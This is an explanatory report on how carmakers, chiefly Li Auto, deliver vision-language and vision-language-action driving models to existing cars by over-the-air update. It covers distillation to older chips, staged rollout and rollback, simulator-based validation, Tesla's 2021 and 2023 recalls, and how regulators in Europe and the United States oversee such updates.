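# Over-the-air updates that add vision-language models to production cars, and how their safety is validated

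## How cars on the road receive new driving software, and where vision-language models fit

An over-the-air (OTA) update is new software that a carmaker sends wirelessly to a car it has already sold. In some cars these updates reach only the navigation and entertainment systems, but in others they can also alter driver assistance, as Mihalascu explains in *Yes, Your Car Needs Software Updates. Even After You Buy It*. The practice is widespread. BMW Group's *10 million and counting* reported that more than nine million of the company's cars could receive updates.

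Since 2024, some updates have included vision-language models or networks derived from them. A vision-language model (VLM) is a neural network that takes in images and text and produces text, such as a description of a road scene or driving advice. A vision-language-action model (VLA) extends a VLM to also output driving actions, usually a path for the car to follow.

On 10 September 2026 the Chinese carmaker Li Auto began sending a VLA to nearly a million cars that customers already owned, according to Internet Info Agency's *Li Auto Launches Maha VLA 2.0 and OTA 8.6 on September 10* (2026). Some were 2022 models. The update changed how the cars drove but left their cameras, chips and brakes the same. According to a promotional newspaper report by 张, *理想汽车 OTA 8.6 正式推送马赫 VLA 2.0 上线双平台 近百万老车主同步升级 智能体验跨代跃升* (2026), the updated cars move out earlier around roadworks and stopped vehicles, hesitate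 less before changing lanes, follow more promptly when the car ahead pulls away, and brake and accelerate less often when others cut in. The report presents all four changes as improvements, but each also affects how much room and time the car leaves for other people, and owners never see the tests needed to establish whether that is safe.

### From training to rollback

Work on such an update starts in a data centre, where engineers retrain the network on recordings of driving, often adding examples of situations that the current version handles badly. The resulting model is usually too large to run in a car, and a car keeps the same chip for its whole life. For older cars, which have weaker chips, the maker therefore uses distillation, which means training a smaller model to imitate a larger one. Engineers give both models the same scene, measure how much the smaller model's output (the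 "student") differs from the larger model's (the "teacher"), and adjust the student's weights, which are its internal numbers, to reduce the difference. In the classic form of distillation, the student learns from all of the teacher's probabilities, so it also learns how the teacher ranked the options it rejected.

A student model can match its teacher on every single scene and still drive worse, because driving is a chain of decisions, as 智见Time (2026) explains in *近百万辆老车背后，理想的跨平台技术答卷*. A student that brakes slightly late ends up in a situation the teacher would not have produced and the training recordings may not contain. Its next decision is then a little worse, and the errors accumulate. Li Auto addressed this by letting the student generate its own drives and having the teacher correct them.

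According to the same column, the two types of chip in Li Auto's older cars store numbers in different compact formats, one with evenly spaced steps and one whose steps widen as the numbers grow, so engineers had to design and compress a separate student model for each. A single version name can therefore cover several models, and a good test result on one chip does not automatically hold for the other.

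According to the column, Li Auto then tests the algorithm, runs simulations, makes first drives in real cars, and finally drives in several cities. The column gives no pass marks or failure rates. Testers most need to find regressions, which are situations that the old software version handled correctly and the new one does not. Tesla's staff found one in October 2021, when chief executive Elon Musk announced a "regression in some left turns at traffic lights" in a coming version (Reuters, 2021).

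Makers can also test new software in shadow mode, where it runs in customers' cars without controlling them and its choices are compared with what the driver did. This exposes the software to far more roads than test drivers could cover. But because the human is driving, shadow mode doesn't test how the software would handle the consequences of its own mistakes, such as braking late.

When a version passes, the maker packs it into a file and signs it with a code that only the holder of the maker's secret key can produce. The car checks this code before installing anything and rejects the file if someone has altered it. This check confirms where the file came from but doesn't test how the model inside will drive. UNECE's *UN Regulation No 156* (2021), the international rule on vehicle software updates, requires the maker to record each update's purpose, the functions it may affect, whether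 it changes anything that an authority has approved, and confirmation that it passed verification and validation.

The maker may then release the update in stages, sending it to a small group of cars first and widening the group if no problem appears. The protection this gives depends on how far those cars drive before the group is widened. If the first group has 1,000 cars and each covers 40 kilometres a day, they drive 40,000 kilometres a day in total, so a fault that occurs once in a million kilometres would appear on average once every 25 days. A stage that lasts only a weekend would therefore catch mainly faults that occur much more often.

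Accounts disagree on whether Li Auto released the update in stages. 张 praises the company for sending it to everyone at once. Li Auto's chief executive, Li Xiang, wrote on the day of the release that it would go out progressively, according to 第一财经's *理想汽车李想：马赫VLA 2.0开始陆续推送至已交付AD Max车型* (2026). He may have meant only that downloads would be queued. Neither account mentions a pause to examine results from the first cars.

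Cars install updates while parked, and in many cars installation is a separate step from the download. BMW's customers, for example, start each installation themselves. In a common design, the car has two storage areas for software. It installs the new version in the spare area, restarts from it, and returns to the old version if the start-up checks fail. According to slides by Zastrow (2021), of the carmaker Stellantis, the UN regulation requires that the car be able to restore the previous version after a failed update. A summary by the engineering firm Intecs Solutions (2021) adds that the car may begin an update only if it has enough power to finish. A failed update here means a failed installation, so the start-up checks will not restore the old version if a new model installs correctly but misjudges cyclists.

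Finding that kind of failure takes monitoring, and a Tesla update from October 2021 shows how the last steps work when a fault has to be fixed quickly. *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 21V-846* (2021), which Tesla filed with the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road safety regulator, gives the chronology. Late on Saturday 23 October, Tesla released the update to a limited group of owners who were trying out its driver-assistance software. By the next morning, customers were reporting false collision warnings and emergency braking for no reason. Within hours, Tesla cancelled the update on cars that had not installed it. On affected cars, it switched off the warning and automatic braking functions, restored an earlier version, or did both. Engineers reproduced the fault that evening, tested a correction overnight and began sending it out on Monday morning.

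The filing covers 11,728 cars and 39 customer reports, and Tesla knew of no crashes or injuries. The Drive's *Tesla Pulls FSD Beta Update, Issues Quick Fix After Harsh Driver Feedback* describes a Tesla that had updated overnight and reportedly braked hard, tried to steer around an object that was not there and almost hit another car. Autopilot, Tesla's driver assistance, was off at the time.

Recovery within two days is fast for the car industry, where a repair used to mean a visit to a workshop. But reports arrived by breakfast because the fault was frequent and obvious, and the emergency measures left some cars without automatic emergency braking for a time. Tesla had caught the problem with left turns in testing but missed this one. According to Carsales, Musk replied in defence that Tesla's own testers could not try out every version of the hardware in every situation. That is true of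 every maker, and it means that some testing happens while customers are driving.

### Where a language-capable model can sit

A model that handles language can work in a car as a cabin assistant, as an adviser beside the driving model, or as the driving model itself. What a mistake can do depends on which of these roles the model has. Suppose a small sign on a street reserves the kerb lane for buses from seven to nine in the morning. At ten to nine, a car that needs to turn at the next junction comes up behind a queue in the adjacent lane. The kerb lane is still closed to cars.

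With a **cabin assistant**, the driver asks aloud whether the lane is open. The model reads the sign in a camera image, compares it with the clock and replies. If it misreads the nine as an eight and answers yes, the steering and braking software doesn't receive that answer. The error affects where the car goes only if the driver believes the answer and steers into the lane. If the reply appears on a screen, reading it also takes the driver's eyes off the street.

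An **adviser** is a VLM that sends its answer to the driving software. It runs alongside an end-to-end model, a single trained network that maps sensor data to a driving path in place of separate hand-built modules. The VLM reads a road sign and passes on a short message such as "kerb lane closed", which the driving model uses as one more input when it plans. If the VLM misreads the sign, the car itself may move into a bus lane, and the driver has to notice and intervene. Li Auto released a pairing of this kind in October 2024 (Gasgoo, *Li Auto rolls out ‘end-to-end + VLM’ smart driving system via OTA*, 2024).

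The two models are kept separate because a VLM is too slow for the car's control loop. *Rethinking Language's Role in Efficient VLA for Autonomous Vehicles* (Guo and Su, 2026) reports that one cycle of the loop takes 20 to 100 milliseconds, while one VLM answer takes 500 to 2,000 milliseconds on typical onboard hardware. At 50 kilometres an hour, a car travels between 7 and 28 metres while it waits for that answer. This delay is acceptable for reading a fixed sign but too long for reacting to a child stepping off the kerb.

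Some designs save more time by running the VLM only when a scene looks difficult. DualDriveVLA, one of the systems that Guo and Su review, ran it in about 15% of scenarios and was 1.9 times as fast as a version that always used the VLM. It scored 91.0 on a standard planning benchmark, compared with 92.1 for a related system that ran both models every time and chose the better output. The trigger is the weak point because a quiet street with a small sign does not look difficult, so the system may never run the VLM there.

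When the language-capable model is **the driving model itself**, it takes in camera images and outputs a path. *Vision-Language-Action Safety* (Li, Yin and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual construction: a visual encoder turns images into numerical features, a language model combines them with any instruction, and an action decoder converts the result into movement. In the bus-lane scene, the model can keep the car out of the lane without ever producing a message that the lane is closed. An engineer looking only at the path then cannot tell whether the model read the hours on the sign or had merely learned that cars in its training recordings seldom used lanes painted that way. The difference would matter at ten past nine, when a model that read the sign could use the lane and one that had learned the pattern would probably still avoid it.

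Systems called VLAs differ in how much they use language in the car. Guo and Su sort them along a range, from those that generate text for every camera frame to those that used language only in training. Orion-Lite, a student model with 0.1 billion weights and no language component, is at the latter end. It outscored its 7-billion-weight teacher on one driving benchmark. A car with such a model may drive well but be unable to explain a turn in words.

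The positions also overlap in a real product. Li Auto sent out another update two months after its September release. According to 闫 (2026), in *理想汽车推送OTA 8.7版本 智驾、座舱及电动体验多项升级*, it improved the driving model's grasp of compound spoken commands and its handling of ambiguous ones. This feels like a cabin assistant to the person speaking, but a misunderstood command can now change the car's path.

### Why a retrained model is hard to contain

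Suppose the city extends its bus-lane hours to ten o'clock and puts up redesigned signs that the car misreads. If ordinary code interprets the signs, an engineer finds the function responsible, changes a few lines and has a colleague compare the old and new text. Software tools list every other part of the program that uses the function. The engineer can be fairly confident that the change won't affect how the car handles roundabouts, because the code for roundabouts hasn't changed.

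A learned model has no such function. Li and colleagues give the objective by which most VLAs learn from demonstrations:

$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = -\,\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t} \log \pi_\theta(a_t \mid o_{\le t},\, l)\right]$$

Here $a_t$ is the demonstrator's action at moment $t$, $o_{\le t}$ is everything the sensors had recorded up to then, and $l$ is the instruction. The term $\pi_\theta$ is the probability that the model gives to the demonstrator's action, and training adjusts the weights $\theta$ to make that probability high on average over all the recordings. The model uses the same weights for bus lanes, roundabouts and children on scooters. When engineers add a thousand recordings of the new sign and train again, the weights change to fit them, and the new weights apply in every other situation too. Because the objective is an average, it can improve while performance in some rare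 situation gets worse.

Comparing the old and new files does not help, because it yields millions or billions of slightly different numbers with no indication of which roads they concern. Engineers can freeze part of the network, often the visual encoder, but changes to the remaining weights can still affect any driving situation. Engineers therefore have to test the new version, in simulation and on roads, on everything the old version could do, although nobody has a complete list of those abilities.

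A bug in conventional code can also change how a car's neural networks behave, without any retraining. Tesla's false braking in 2021 began with such a bug, in which two chips lost contact when the car woke from a low-power state. The neural networks on one of them then ran irregularly and produced wrong speeds for nearby vehicles, and the braking function reacted to those speeds. Engineers found the cause within a day and could reproduce the fault at will. A retrained model that now hesitates at certain junctions may be harder to correct, because there may be no single line of code at fault. The usual fix is more training, which brings the same uncertainty about side effects.

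Shared weights are also why carmakers want these models. One round of training can improve how a car drives in thousands of situations that no programmer had thought to write rules for.

### Who is responsible and who checks

In most of the cases below, the cars have Level 2 driver assistance, which steers, brakes and accelerates while the driver must supervise and stays responsible. Chinese rules call it combined driver assistance. The Drive noted that Tesla told California's regulators its Full Self-Driving software was Level 2, so the driver had to catch its mistakes despite its name.

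Updates make it harder for drivers to supervise the system. After some months, a driver knows the junction where the system brakes late and is ready to brake there. A new version may fix that problem but create another across town, where the driver doesn't expect it. The UN regulation requires makers to tell users about changes to the car's functions. But drivers can't learn where to be careful from a notice that lane changes are now more decisive, and the maker may not know either.

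The maker addresses its share of the responsibility with a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. When a driving model is updated, the argument has to cover the new version, and evidence about the old version applies only to the extent that the two behave alike.

Countries differ on when a public authority reviews driving software. In Europe, a maker needs a public authority's permission, called type approval, before it may sell a vehicle or system or put it on the road. Under the UN regulation, the maker must also determine whether an update means that earlier test results no longer cover the car. This is easy for a changed warning light, but inspection cannot settle it for a retrained driving model. The authority does not drive each new version under this regulation. *Cyber Security and Software Updating*, guidance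 from the British approval body VCA, describes the regulation as "audit based", meaning that officials assess the maker's management system for updates and interview the people involved. Separate approval rules govern the driving functions.

The United States relies on self-certification, in which the maker declares that its cars meet the standards and the regulator, NHTSA, checks afterwards. If either finds a safety defect, the maker recalls the cars, which means running a formal campaign to fix them. An over-the-air update can be the whole remedy, with no visit to a garage. In February 2023 Tesla recalled 362,758 cars over the behaviour of its Full Self-Driving software and fixed them with an over-the-air update. NHTSA had raised its concerns on 25 January, according to Fortune (2023), and Tesla agreed to the recall on 7 February "while not concurring with the agency's analysis". The disputed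 version stayed in use on the road until the new software arrived.

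## Li Auto's updates, from a separate vision-language model to a combined driving model

Li Auto changed the basic design of the driving model in its customers' cars three times between October 2024 and September 2026. It first released an end-to-end model advised by a separate VLM, then merged the two into a VLA, and then released a compressed version of a larger VLA trained for newer cars. All three went to cars with AD Max, its more capable driver-assistance package, which runs on NVIDIA's Orin-X chip or the newer Thor-U. Car models launched since May 2026 use Li Auto's own M100 chip and receive separate updates.

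| Release | Date | Driving software | Cars |
|---|---|---|---|
| OTA 6.4 | 23 October 2024 | End-to-end model with a separate VLM | AD Max versions of the MEGA, L9, L8, L7 and L6 |
| OTA 7.0 | 16 January 2025 | The same pairing, for highways and cities | AD Max cars |
| OTA 8.0 | Planned for September 2025 | First VLA | All AD Max cars |
| OTA 8.2 | 21 January 2026 | VLA with added reinforcement learning | Cars with the VLA |
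| OTA 8.6 | 10 September 2026 | MACH VLA 2.0, distilled | Nearly one million AD Max cars from 2022 to 2025 |
| OTA 9.2 | 6 November 2026 | MACH VLA 2.5 | Newer cars with the M100 |
| OTA 8.7 | 11 November 2026 | Changes to the distilled MACH VLA | The older cars |

Only OTA 8.6 came with a car count. Total deliveries are a less precise guide because they include cars without AD Max. They had passed 1.43 million by the end of September 2025, according to Gasgoo's *Li Auto delivers 33,951 new vehicles in Sept. 2025* (2025), and reached 1,733,687 by the end of June 2026, according to Li Auto's *Interim Results Announcement for the Six Months Ended June 30, 2026* (2026).

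### A fast driving model with a slow adviser

Researchers at Tsinghua University and Li Auto published the first design in *DriveVLM* (Tian, Gu and colleagues, 2024), months before customers received it. The design addressed a gap in existing driving software, whose object detectors recognise familiar kinds of object and so can miss road debris or an unusual animal. A VLM can often describe such things, and can also interpret a police officer's gesture, but it estimates distances poorly and responds slowly. The researchers therefore added a VLM alongside a conventional driving system.

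The VLM receives current camera images and those from one, two and three seconds earlier. It first describes the weather, the time of day, the type of road and the lanes. Then it picks out the few objects most likely to affect the car and notes what matters about each, such as a truck's oversized load or a cyclist's direction. From this summary, the route and the car's speed, it produces a sequence of "meta-actions", short-term decisions of 17 kinds, such as slowing down, waiting or changing lanes. It adds a sentence stating what the car should do, in response to what, and for how long. Finally, it writes out a path as a list of coordinates.

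That path is the advice that reaches the planner:

$$W_{\text{fast}} = \text{Planner}([W_{\text{slow}}, f])$$

Here $W_{\text{slow}}$ is the VLM's path, $f$ stands for the planner's other inputs, and $W_{\text{fast}}$ is the refined path. An iterative planner starts its search from the VLM's path, while a neural planner takes that path as an extra input, and either may depart from it. The two systems run at their own rates, and the planner can continue without a new path from the VLM. The car may therefore avoid a bad manoeuvre even when the VLM's path is bad, but a good path may also have no effect.

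The team tested the VLM's scene descriptions and meta-actions separately from the paths. They searched a large store of driving recordings for rare objects and difficult situations, and annotators wrote down what mattered in each scene and what the car should do. A language model scored each VLM's description against the annotators' version, and an algorithm compared the sequences of meta-actions. DriveVLM scored 0.71 for description and 0.37 for actions, compared with 0.38 and 0.19 for OpenAI's GPT-4V. The comparison favours DriveVLM because the team had trained it on scenes from the same collection, while GPT-4V was given only examples in its prompt. GPT-4V also lost points for adding details that the scoring method treated as invented.

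Tian and colleagues tested the planned paths on nuScenes, a public collection of 1,000 city scenes of about 20 seconds each. A model receives the recording up to some moment and plans the next three seconds. The researchers measure how far the plan lies from the path the human driver took and how often such plans would have led to a collision.

| Planner | Average distance from the human's path | Plans with a collision |
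|---|---|---|
| UniAD, an end-to-end model | 1.03 m | 0.31% |
| Small network similar to AD-MLP | 0.44 m | 0.20% |
| VAD, another end-to-end model | 0.37 m | 0.14% |
| DriveVLM alone | 0.40 m | 0.27% |
| DriveVLM combined with VAD | 0.31 m | 0.10% |

When the VLM planned alone, its plans led to collisions almost twice as often as VAD's. Combining it with VAD reduced collisions by about four in every 10,000 plans, but even that gain is hard to interpret. A network of the AD-MLP type, which plans from the car's recent motion without camera images, beat UniAD, which uses them, on both measures. This means the test mostly rewards plans that continue the car's recent motion. The car also never acts on its plan in this test, so an error doesn't affect the next decision.

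These scores are for a VLM with 9.6 billion weights, but the Orin-X chip that ran the VLM in the test car had room only for models with fewer than four billion. A second Orin-X ran the driving model. The team shrank the image data by 75%, stored each weight in four bits and reduced the average answer time to 410 milliseconds. In one trial they also cut the vocabulary to the 1,024 most frequent words, which reduced the time for writing an answer from 0.13 to 0.07 seconds. A VLM with this smaller vocabulary can still report a pothole, but it may lack words for the rare objects it was added to identify. The team offered a video as evidence that the system worked on the road.

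Li Auto presented its production version on 5 July 2024. According to KrASIA's *Li Auto advances in self-driving tech*, the company's VLM had 2.2 billion weights, and engineers had cut its response time in the car from 4.1 seconds to 0.3. Li Auto expected the fast model to be enough for 95% of driving and the VLM to help with the other 5%. For instance, if the car approached a pothole at 40 kilometres an hour, the VLM would suggest slowing to 32.

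Industry engineers warned in the same article that faults would be harder to trace, because one network now learned object detection and planning together. Early users began trying the pairing that month, and OTA 6.4 brought it to all eligible cars in October. Gasgoo reported better handling of roundabouts, bus lanes, potholes and unlit roads but gave no test results.

OTA 7.0 followed less than three months later. Gabriella reported in *Li Auto rolls out OTA 7.0 system update* that it enabled the VLM to recognise snow and added new highway behaviour in fog, with the stated goal of driving with "zero takeovers". It also showed the system's reasoning on the central screen, so that owners could follow it near a school or a bus lane. Li Auto expected this to increase trust. The display could reliably indicate the car's next move only if the driving model made good use of the VLM's output, and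 six months later the company acknowledged that the driving model often had trouble doing so.

### Why Li Auto merged the two models

In a July 2025 interview that appears in 42HOW's *LI Auto i8 Launches*, Lang Xianpeng, Li Auto's head of driving development, acknowledged that the end-to-end model had struggled to understand what the VLM was conveying. He compared the end-to-end model to a monkey that has learned to perform for bananas without knowing why. One likely cause of the difficulty is the training data, which consists of recordings of human drivers who received no messages from a VLM. The model therefore cannot learn from these recordings how much weight to give such messages.

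The VLA removes the handover, so engineers can train the whole chain towards better driving. It also runs faster, at about ten cycles a second compared with about three for the separate VLM, according to Lang. Owners gained spoken commands such as "move forward 50 meters", and the car could remember a driver's preferred speed on a given road. But engineers can no longer check separately whether the VLM misread a sign or the planner ignored a correct reading.

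Despite the name, it is not clear how much of the reasoning still takes the form of language. In June 2026, 国仁 and 颐圣 (2026), in *32问理想AI转型*, asked Li Auto's managers whether MACH VLA, the generation built for the M100, still had an "L" for language. Zhan Kun, who leads work on the company's foundation models, answered that the model should be built on vision, which suits three-dimensional space better, and that language served as "intermediate supervision". In this kind of training, engineers also train the model to make correct statements about a scene, which makes its internal features more likely to represent what the statements describe.

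Xie Yan, the chief technology officer, argued that language helps a driving model handle things it has never encountered. A car that has never met an elephant on the road, for example, must still work out that hitting one could overturn the car. Billions of kilometres of driving data might eventually teach a model this, he said, but people know it without having seen the accident, and a model can learn it through language. The argument is plausible, although XPeng, another Chinese carmaker, reached the opposite conclusion and removed language from its driving model. To settle the question, someone would have to train the same model with and without language and compare the two on scenes that neither had seen.

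The first VLA reached older cars later than planned. In May 2025, 环球网, a Chinese news site, reported that both Thor-U cars and those with two Orin-X chips, including the L9 from 2022, would get it in the second half of the year. At the i8 launch in July, Li Auto promised it for August. A company release in Automotive World's *Ideal Auto delivered 28529 vehicles in August 2025* (2025) then gave the date as September, as part of OTA 8.0. Lang had said in July that the new version scored only slightly better than the old one on Li Auto's own measures and that the company wanted a noticeable improvement before a wide release, which may explain the delay. Regulation can also affect what an update contains. A blogger quoted in ChinaEVHome's *Li Auto VLA Remote Summon Reported* (2025) said that carmakers must file driver-assistance updates with the authorities before releasing them.

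Gasgoo's *Li Auto OTA 8.2 Update Released, Enhanced VLA Driver Model Launches* reports that Li Auto used reinforcement learning to change how the VLA followed other vehicles, adjusted its distance and negotiated turns across traffic. In reinforcement learning, the model tries actions, receives a score for the result and adjusts its weights to raise the score. It can train on situations that are rare in recordings of human driving, such as near-collisions in fog. But it learns whatever the score rewards, so Li Auto has to decide how much a smoother ride is worth compared with another half metre of clearance. The company presented the changes as improvements in comfort, and has not published how it weighs comfort against distance.

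### Testing in a simulated world

In 2023, Li Auto drove about 1.57 million test kilometres in real cars at 18 yuan per kilometre, Lang told 42HOW. In the first half of 2025, it tested over 40 million kilometres, only 20,000 of them in a real car, at an average of half a yuan per kilometre. It covered 25 times the distance, and the total cost fell from about 28 million yuan to 20 million. Li Auto is the only source for these figures.

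The 20,000 kilometres of real test driving is very little for an update that goes to so many cars. A million cars that each cover 40 kilometres a day together drive that far in under a minute. The case for the VLA's safety therefore depends almost entirely on the simulator, which Lang said could "fully rival" tests in real cars.

The simulator is a learned world model, a set of neural networks that produce the images a car's cameras would record as the car moves. According to KrASIA, it combines two techniques. The first reconstructs a recorded drive as a three-dimensional scene made of many small, soft-edged blobs of colour, which a computer can draw from a new viewpoint. The second uses a diffusion model, the kind of network behind many image generators, to create scenes or change existing ones. For example, engineers can turn a recording of a motorway toll gate into versions set at dusk,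 in fog or on a rainy night.

In a simulated drive, the driving model receives camera images and plans a path. The simulator moves the car along that path and generates what the cameras would see next, and the cycle repeats. Unlike in the nuScenes test, braking late affects the rest of the drive. When a version fails, Li Auto's system creates variants of the scene and uses them for further training. Engineers can also run two versions through the same scene, which they can't do in a road test, so simulation works well for finding regressions in situations the company has already recorded.

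The simulation is most reliable close to the recorded drive. Suppose a customer's car once passed a parked van with one metre to spare, and the new model swings out by three metres. No camera recorded the view from there, so the simulator has to generate what was behind the van. An empty pavement and a child about to step out may both fit the recording. In a simple replay, an oncoming driver also does exactly what that driver did on the day, even if the simulated car is now in the way. To make the driver react, engineers need a model of human behaviour, which can also be wrong.

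Errors of this kind matter more because Li Auto also trains its driving models in simulation. If simulated drivers give way too readily, reinforcement learning will teach the car to push in, and tests in the same simulator will then score this as success. The company is relying more on this method. Internet Info Agency (2026) reported that MindVLA-o1, which Zhan presented in March 2026, was trained by reinforcement learning in Li Auto's own simulator and also contained its own world model for predicting what might happen next. In June the company announced that it had expanded reinforcement learning fifteenfold for MACH VLA, according to 凤凰网科技's *理想汽车宣布下半年马赫VLA能力持续进化，Q4对齐特斯拉FSD V14* (2026).

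Lang said that Li Auto had been checking its simulator since the 2024 end-to-end version and had found it reliable. The company has not published a comparison of the same manoeuvres in simulation and on the road, with a count of how often the simulator passed a version that failed in reality. Such a comparison would be strong evidence of how reliable the simulator is.

Li Auto has disclosed more about how it decides that a version is ready. It compared the first VLA with OTA 7.5, its last end-to-end release. Lang said that the new version did slightly better overall, though some scores might fluctuate. Because a higher total can hide regressions, an outsider would need the list of scenes that the old version passed and the new one failed, with the company's reasons for accepting each failure, to judge the release. Li Auto has released neither the list nor the scores.

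Lang also said that drivers using the paired end-to-end model and VLM took over about once every 200 kilometres, compared with roughly once every 10 kilometres in the years of hand-written rules. The accident rates Lang gave were about one every 3 million kilometres with assistance on and one every 600,000 kilometres without it. Elsewhere in the interview, the figures with assistance are 100 kilometres between interventions and 3.5 to 4 million kilometres between accidents. The comparison with unassisted driving is also weak, because a human supervises the assisted car and chooses when to switch assistance on.

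Taken at face value, a rate of one intervention every 200 kilometres means that test drivers would see about 100 interventions in 20,000 kilometres, enough to notice if the new version needed twice as many. But at one accident every 3 million kilometres, they would most likely see no accidents over that distance, even if the new version had them five times as often as the old one.

Li Auto's 2024 early-user programme could fill part of this gap. Volunteers drove the end-to-end pairing on their own commutes and in their own cities for about three months before the general release. The release announcements gave neither the number of volunteers nor the faults they found. For OTA 8.6, 智见Time mentions no volunteer stage and describes user feedback only as material for later versions. The column also gives no distance for any of the road tests, so the 2025 figures cannot simply be applied to the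 model released in 2026.

After release, customers' cars supply new test scenes. Zhan told 国仁 and 颐圣 that the cars upload only the situations that a small onboard network classifies as difficult. Software in the data centre then evaluates the outcome of each manoeuvre, such as how much room the car behind had after a lane change, and keeps good human driving as training data. This finds hard cases efficiently, but only those the network classifies as hard. If a car misreads a sign with complete confidence and the driver doesn't react, the network may classify the situation as easy and not upload it.

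At the June 2026 presentation, Li Auto announced that its driver assistance had avoided 17,273,307 safety risks, 55,671 of them major (刘俊宏, 2026, *理想汽车再进化*). One video showed a car travelling at 120 kilometres an hour that braked for an overturned vehicle with only one light visible, then steered around it. Without a definition of a risk, nobody outside the company can tell how many of these events would have ended in a collision. The total also does not count risks that the system missed or created, and it combines several years of software, so it cannot show whether one version was safer than the one before.

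### Fitting the M100's model into older cars

Li Auto trained MACH VLA for the M100, a chip that almost none of its existing customers had. The chip can perform 1,280 trillion operations per second (TOPS). AutoLab's *OTA情报局* (2026) reports less than half that for the older cars, although 环球网 lists the Thor-U chip at 700 TOPS, slightly more than half. The model's design is also new. According to Li Auto, MACH VLA combines camera and lidar data in a single three-dimensional encoder, then handles perception, prediction and planning in one large network.

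According to 智见Time, engineers shrank the student models to fit the older chips. They discarded information that successive images repeat, which left the network fewer features to process. They also used an automated search to find a combination of layers and widths that kept as much ability as possible within the chip's limits. Then they rounded the weights to coarser numbers. To calibrate the rounding, engineers run sample scenes through the network, see how large its internal numbers get and choose a scale to match. They also decide which layers need finer numbers.

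Each of these steps can remove something the large model's test results depended on. A distant cyclist may occupy only a few pixels and barely change between images, so a method that discards repetition could discard part of the cyclist. Calibration on ordinary traffic may set a scale that distorts the response to a rare scene. The steps also affect one another. If engineers shorten the input again to save time, the range of the internal numbers changes and they have to repeat the calibration.

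A student could agree with its teacher at a high rate and still have such losses. Suppose engineers compare them on 100,000 scenes, of which 50 show a person stepping out from behind a parked vehicle. A student that failed all 50 and matched its teacher everywhere else would agree with it 99.95% of the time. Zhan, as quoted by 智见Time, described a more demanding goal than agreement, in which the student keeps the teacher's way of representing a scene and reaching decisions, as well as its outputs. According to the column, two models may both steer around an obstacle and still differ in ability, because one may not change its choice when the conditions change. To test for that, engineers have to vary each scene, for example by moving an oncoming car closer, and check that the student changes its choice where the teacher does.

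The cars differ in more than their chips. Li Auto fits the new L9 and L8 with steer-by-wire, an electronic link in place of a mechanical steering column, and gives their top versions electro-mechanical brakes. The new L6 has upgraded sensors. In June the company announced that MACH VLA's total response time was 40% shorter than before, partly because the chassis responds 38% faster, according to 刘俊宏. A software update cannot replace a 2022 car's brakes, so even a student model that reproduced the teacher's every decision would carry out some of them later. A gap in traffic that is safe for the new L9 could therefore be too short for the old one.

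In July 2025, Lang told 42HOW that tests of the first VLA showed no difference in ability between Orin-X and Thor-U, and that it ran at ten cycles a second on both. Keeping up was an achievement for the Orin-X, a chip from 2022, but the equal rate doesn't show that the models made the same decisions. Lang acknowledged that differences between the i8's chassis and the L9's might affect comfort.

An owner needs to know how the student compares with the software the car ran the day before, not with the teacher. A student can fall well short of the teacher and still be a clear improvement on the previous VLA. But if the teacher has a fault that the previous VLA had overcome, a student that closely matches the teacher can reintroduce it. Engineers therefore need to compare the old and new software directly on each chip, and to repeat the comparison across the seven model lines that received OTA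 8.6. Li Auto has reported several rounds of validation for the two chips but no results for either.

Road experience with the large model can't fill the gap either, because comparatively few cars had run it. *理想高管解读财报* (雷建平, 2026) reports that Li Auto had delivered just over 50,000 M100 chips by August 2026. Some cars use two of them, so the distilled model went to perhaps twenty times as many cars as the original had. The software diverged further two months later. *理想OTA 9.2重磅升级* (十三号胡同, 2026) reports that on 6 November the newer cars received MACH VLA 2.5, which can reverse out of a narrow road to let another car through and has a new perception model that detects objects up to 300 metres ahead. The older cars stayed on the distilled MACH VLA.

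### Owners' complaints and the updates that followed

Before Li Auto distilled the large model, many owners of the top version of the new L9, which went on sale in May 2026, complained that the model changed lanes timidly and accelerated too gently. When 国仁 and 颐圣 asked the managers about this in June, Xie replied that the system's internal scores were much higher than before and that a later version would improve acceleration. Zhan said the slowness was a choice of style that favoured comfort.

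Both answers may be true. If so, Li Auto's scores could rise while owners thought the car had got worse, because the scores either left out what the owners had noticed or gave it little weight. In the same interview, Zhan said the company needed a very good way of evaluating its models and wanted to work out with users and journalists how to balance a sense of safety, comfort and efficiency. Timid driving can also be unsafe, because a car that hesitates halfway through a lane change stays in other drivers' way for longer, and its own driver may lose patience and take over at an awkward moment.

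Reports on the distilled version are few and mixed. AutoLab found noticeable improvements in lane changes at junctions and in steering around pedestrians. Its article says owners most often commented that the car drove "more like a person", but doesn't say how many owners commented or how AutoLab collected their comments.

Six days after the release, a driver posted a complaint (38号工位, 2026, *理想V8.6.0被吐槽红绿灯起步慢，未变道直行或致闯红灯*). The driver said the car was slow to start at green lights. After one junction, it stayed in a left-turn lane when it should have moved quickly into a lane on the right that went straight on, and the driver believed it would have run the next red light without intervention. A single post doesn't establish how common the fault was. It also doesn't establish whether the fault was a regression, because the driver didn't say how the previous version had handled the same junction.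 If the car had uploaded the recording, Li Auto could have checked for a regression by replaying it with both versions.

The next update for the older cars, OTA 8.7, arrived on 11 November with changes related to both kinds of complaint. According to 闫, drivers could now choose between a "standard" and an "efficient" style, and the car slowed down earlier at T-junctions, on narrow roads and when moving between main and side roads. The choice of style may be a response to owners who found the car sluggish. The earlier slowing suggests that engineers thought the September version sometimes approached such places too fast. Li Auto described both changes as improvements and did not link them to any complaint, so owners cannot tell whether the company fixed a fault or changed a preference.

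## XPeng's VLA 2.0 and the case for removing language from the driving model

XPeng's first VLA converted camera footage into language-like units and then converted those into driving actions. VLA 2.0, which the company began sending to customers' cars in March 2026, skips the middle step. In Electrek's *Xpeng spends $500M/year on AI training to beat Tesla FSD* (2026), Xianming Liu, who leads XPeng's work on driving models, said the model still accepts text and spoken instructions but produces no language while it drives. This is narrower than his well-known claim that "language is poison" for autonomous driving.

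### From camera images to a path

XPENG (2025) calls the design "Vision-Implicit Token-Action". A token is a unit that a model processes, usually a word or part of one in a language model. An implicit token is a set of numbers that the model passes between its stages without matching it to any word. On the street with the part-time bus lane, a model that reasons in language might write "kerb lane closed until nine" and plan from that. VLA 2.0 goes from the image of the sign to a path with no readable step in between.

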